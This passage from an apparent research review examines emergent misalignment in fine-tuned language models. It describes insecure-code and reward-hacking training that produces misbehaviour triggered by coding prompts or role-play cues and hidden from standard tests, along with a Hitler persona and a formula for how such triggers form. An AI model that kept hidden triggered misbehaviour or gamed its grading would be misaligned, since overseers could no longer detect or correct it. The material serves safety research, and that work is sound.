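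| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. GPT-4o's rate was 20% after fine-tuning on insecure code alone. Adding a small amount of ordinary chat was apparently enough to hide nearly all the misbehaviour from tests without that prompt.

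Raising the share of insecure code in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. On one question about what the model would wish for, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Misbehaviour was still detectable when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

Among other coding cues, questions embedded in code templates tended to produce the most misaligned answers, while a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect. This variation looks more like the graded response expected from natural cues than an all-or-nothing trigger. Confining misalignment to coding contexts would do little to protect a company that uses the model for programming, since almost every request would contain a coding cue.

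The cue can be hard to guess even when the subject of the harmful data is known. Dubiński and colleagues trained another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on ordinary chat mixed with plausible but harmful security advice. The model misbehaved when they also asked it to explain the answer to a complete beginner. A tester looking for a security frame would probably try technical language first.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a way to predict which questions a fine-tuned model is more likely to misbehave on. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each test question was from the centre of the training data in the base model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions closer to that centre. They also misbehaved more after training on requests for advice than after training on functions to complete, although the underlying content was the same.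 By this measure, a page of a thriller is presumably far from most users' questions, and a request for a crime story would be closer.

### Good behaviour after bad

Post-training follows pretraining, so the order of the harmful and ordinary examples matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of the model's answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was 0%.

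The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so the remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, mostly on two of the questions. With so few answers, scoring errors could affect the result. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, reports that the usual method found emergent misalignment even in a small Qwen model trained on harmless datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the method had counted some that did not fit the definition.

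Scoring errors are a less likely explanation for rates above 20%, or for the similar misbehaviour that remained in other models. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved under the coding prompt after 10,000 chat examples, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so even after about 43,000. However, later chat training removed far more of GPT-4o's misbehaviour than mixing the same kind of chat into the harmful data did. This is encouraging for developers who worry about pretraining text, because post-training always comes later and usually involves many more examples.

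Chat examples may not help equally in every frame, though, because post-training seems to work best in the frames it covers. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Later safety training removed the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

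### Playing a role

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closer to fiction. They used an existing dataset with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions required an unusual answer format, and the dataset also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved normally unless a question required that format, in which case they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

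The researchers then trained new models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, a developer trains a model with an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, hoping the model will not misbehave without the instruction.

Training with the role-play instruction mostly suppressed the Hitler persona when the test had no system prompt. In nine of ten training runs, the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even in the unusual format. When the test included the instruction, they claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it.

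The format was still necessary, so an ordinary invitation to role-play was not enough. Claims to be Hitler increased much more than misaligned answers, which made up 6% of answers without a system prompt and 13% with the training instruction, compared with 11% in the models trained without that instruction. Although the models readily gave their name as Hitler in a role-play, most of their answers to the standard questions were still acceptable.

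### Wording or meaning

Models also claimed to be Hitler at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that they did not understand the role-play instruction as a person would. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also produced the claims, although the rate ranged from 0% in some training runs to 90% in others. Some prompts produced them even though they shared only a few words with the original.

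The effect of the instruction to be funny may not come from its resemblance to the training prompt, because it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without any role-play instruction. The training instruction is clearer evidence of a learned link, since it raised the rate to nearly 100% in models trained with it but reduced the rate to zero in models trained without it.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a training prompt asking the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, and these models depended much more on the prompt's meaning than the earlier models did. They claimed to be Hitler about 90% of the time with this prompt and never without a system prompt. Some paraphrases with quite different wording also produced the claim, but deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" from the original stopped it.

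One possible reason is that a well-known person from the 20th century is a fairly specific description that fits Hitler, while an unexpected character could be anyone. With the vaguer instruction, the model may have relied more on particular words. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers regard the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

Sometimes a cue triggers misbehavior even though it has no obvious similarity to the training instruction in wording or meaning. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved when told that they were truth-seeking or honest. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. Every training example had the same instruction, so the models could not learn from the data which part of it mattered.

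Fiction in pretraining text varies much more. No single phrase appears in every thriller, so a model has to learn a broader combination of features to recognise one, and should depend less on exact wording than these fine-tuned models do.

Training examples that a model was already more likely to write seem to create weaker cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then asked it the standard questions under that instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, compared with 11.6% when it had written them itself. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers also eliminated misbehaviour under similar and opposite instructions, but Qwen3-32B improved little in a related test.

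In the same kind of trivia experiment, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's private reasoning as well as its wrong answers reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of this improvement didn't require an explanation in the training text, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers used the reasoning model's answers without its reasoning. The reasoning may have helped by explaining that the user wanted a wrong answer, much as a security report explains why it includes an exploit.

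### How clean examples can create a hidden habit

In these experiments, ordinary examples mainly confined misbehaviour that would otherwise have been widespread. Clarke and colleagues found that such examples can also bring out misbehaviour that hardly appears without them. Besides the bird names, they tested Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits how its work is graded.

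All the reward-hacking examples had a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Under that prompt, a model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions, little more than the original model's 4.3%. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of the questions under the grading prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

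The total number of examples stayed at 970, so extra training cannot explain the increase. The figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Clarke and colleagues report the highest rate each run reached under the grading prompt. Even so, the model with far fewer bad examples behaved worse in the frame where it had learned them.

The clean examples worked best when they closely matched the bad ones. Replacing them with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than training on the bad examples alone. In the bird-name experiment, current names for the same species gave the strongest contrast, and general instructions had no effect.

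Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. The fraction of a trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of bad examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour. The constant $c$ is much larger because the trigger is only a small part of each example, so training at first attributes the trait to the task.

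With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give $L \approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 76%. If the match is only $q = 0.01$, $L$ is still about 37%. In one of their experiments with 5,000 bad examples, adding 100,000 clean ones raised the observed rate from 0% to 72%.

The formula suggests that a huge amount of loosely related clean text might supply the same contrast in pretraining that a small amount of closely matched text supplies in fine-tuning. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and general instructions had no effect in some experiments, which suggests that $q$ can be close to zero in practice. Their formula also does not cover how training updates the model. When they used a simpler update method on the bird names, Qwen3-8B learned the old-fashioned manner but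 did not tie it to the name Michael.

### Spillover from fictional training data

What a model learns from fiction does not reliably stay confined to fiction. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that fine-tuning on data consisting mostly of fiction and role-play could make a small research model misaligned. A Claude model had written the data to cause misalignment, refining it over many attempts, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary novels.

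There is also a reason to expect spillover by default. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared models that had become generally misaligned with models that misbehaved only in the area of their training data. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. To get the narrow solution, they had to penalise changes to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

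Ordinary examples may act as a similar penalty. If all the training data is harmful, a model can become malicious in general without predicting any of it less well. Once the data includes helpful chat, a generally malicious model predicts those replies less well, so a disposition limited to one frame fits the data better. This would explain why insecure code alone caused widespread misbehaviour while mixtures mostly caused it in coding contexts. Clarke and colleagues saw the same change with risky financial advice, which made a model misaligned everywhere until they added a trigger to the advice and mixed in general instructions.

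### From assistant replies to pretraining text

Pretraining text is always a mixture, so in this respect it should favour gating even more than the fine-tuning experiments do. A base model that predicted malice everywhere would do badly on most web pages. The results on mixed data are therefore a better guide to pretraining than the original experiment, which used only insecure code.

Pretraining data, however, is much larger and more varied than the data in these experiments. They used thousands of short replies with the same flaw and often the same cue, whereas a pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens, and security writing alone can account for tens of billions. A fine-tuned model can learn one narrow association because almost every harmful example reinforces it. In pretraining text, one person writing about an exploit may explain the flaw, another may boast about it, and a third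 may be selling a product that fixes it. The misalignment rates from fine-tuning therefore cannot be used even as rough estimates for pretraining on such text.

Most of these experiments also tested framing on the assistant's own misconduct. In a thriller or an exploit archive, someone else is speaking, and the base model has no settled assistant persona to damage, so framing may not have the same effect in pretraining.

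The most direct evidence comes from Vetter and colleagues, who compared human-written pages with model-written replies. As far as they know, nobody has produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written text. In a separate check, they fine-tuned models on raw pages that strongly activated 23 misalignment features, each similar in role to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The training made 21 of these features more active. Since the human-written pages did not make models coherently misaligned, text about villains can apparently strengthen a model's internal representation of villainy without making the assistant act on it.

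The unnatural format may partly explain that result, but the result is still a reason to doubt that third-party text affects an assistant as strongly as examples of its own replies do.

### What carries over to security write-ups

The educational control supports the idea that a stated purpose changes what a model learns from harmful code. This probably applies to security write-ups too. A report that presents an exploit to explain a flaw provides a reason for the code other than malice, and the explanation also helps the model predict the text that follows. The educational replies contained the same insecure code as the original dataset. Real reports often go further by describing the damage and recommending a fix.

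The risk that a respectable frame becomes a cue for harmful content may also carry over to pretraining. Many exploit pages include a notice that the material is for educational use, and a user can easily add the same words to a request. A base model would likely learn to predict working attack code after such a notice. But this link between a phrase and a type of content is much narrower than the link between a classroom and sexist opinions in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. These experiments do not show that training on exploit reports makes a model hostile to its users.

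Even without its notice, an exploit page would differ from the insecure code dataset. The harm in that dataset came from hiding a flaw from someone who wanted working code, whereas the purpose of the code in an exploit archive is clear. A closer match in pretraining text is a programming tutorial that presents unsafe code as sound. The flaws in most such tutorials are probably honest mistakes, so the tutorials might teach carelessness more than malice.

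A researcher could compare these kinds of text by placing the same vulnerable functions in security reports, faulty tutorials and thrillers about hackers. Separate copies of a base model would each train on one of these sets, along with the same ordinary text, and then go through identical post-training. The researcher would ask each assistant for everyday code, sometimes with a note about educational purposes, and count the security flaws it failed to mention. The standard questions about world rulers and dinner guests would test whether any harm had spread beyond code.
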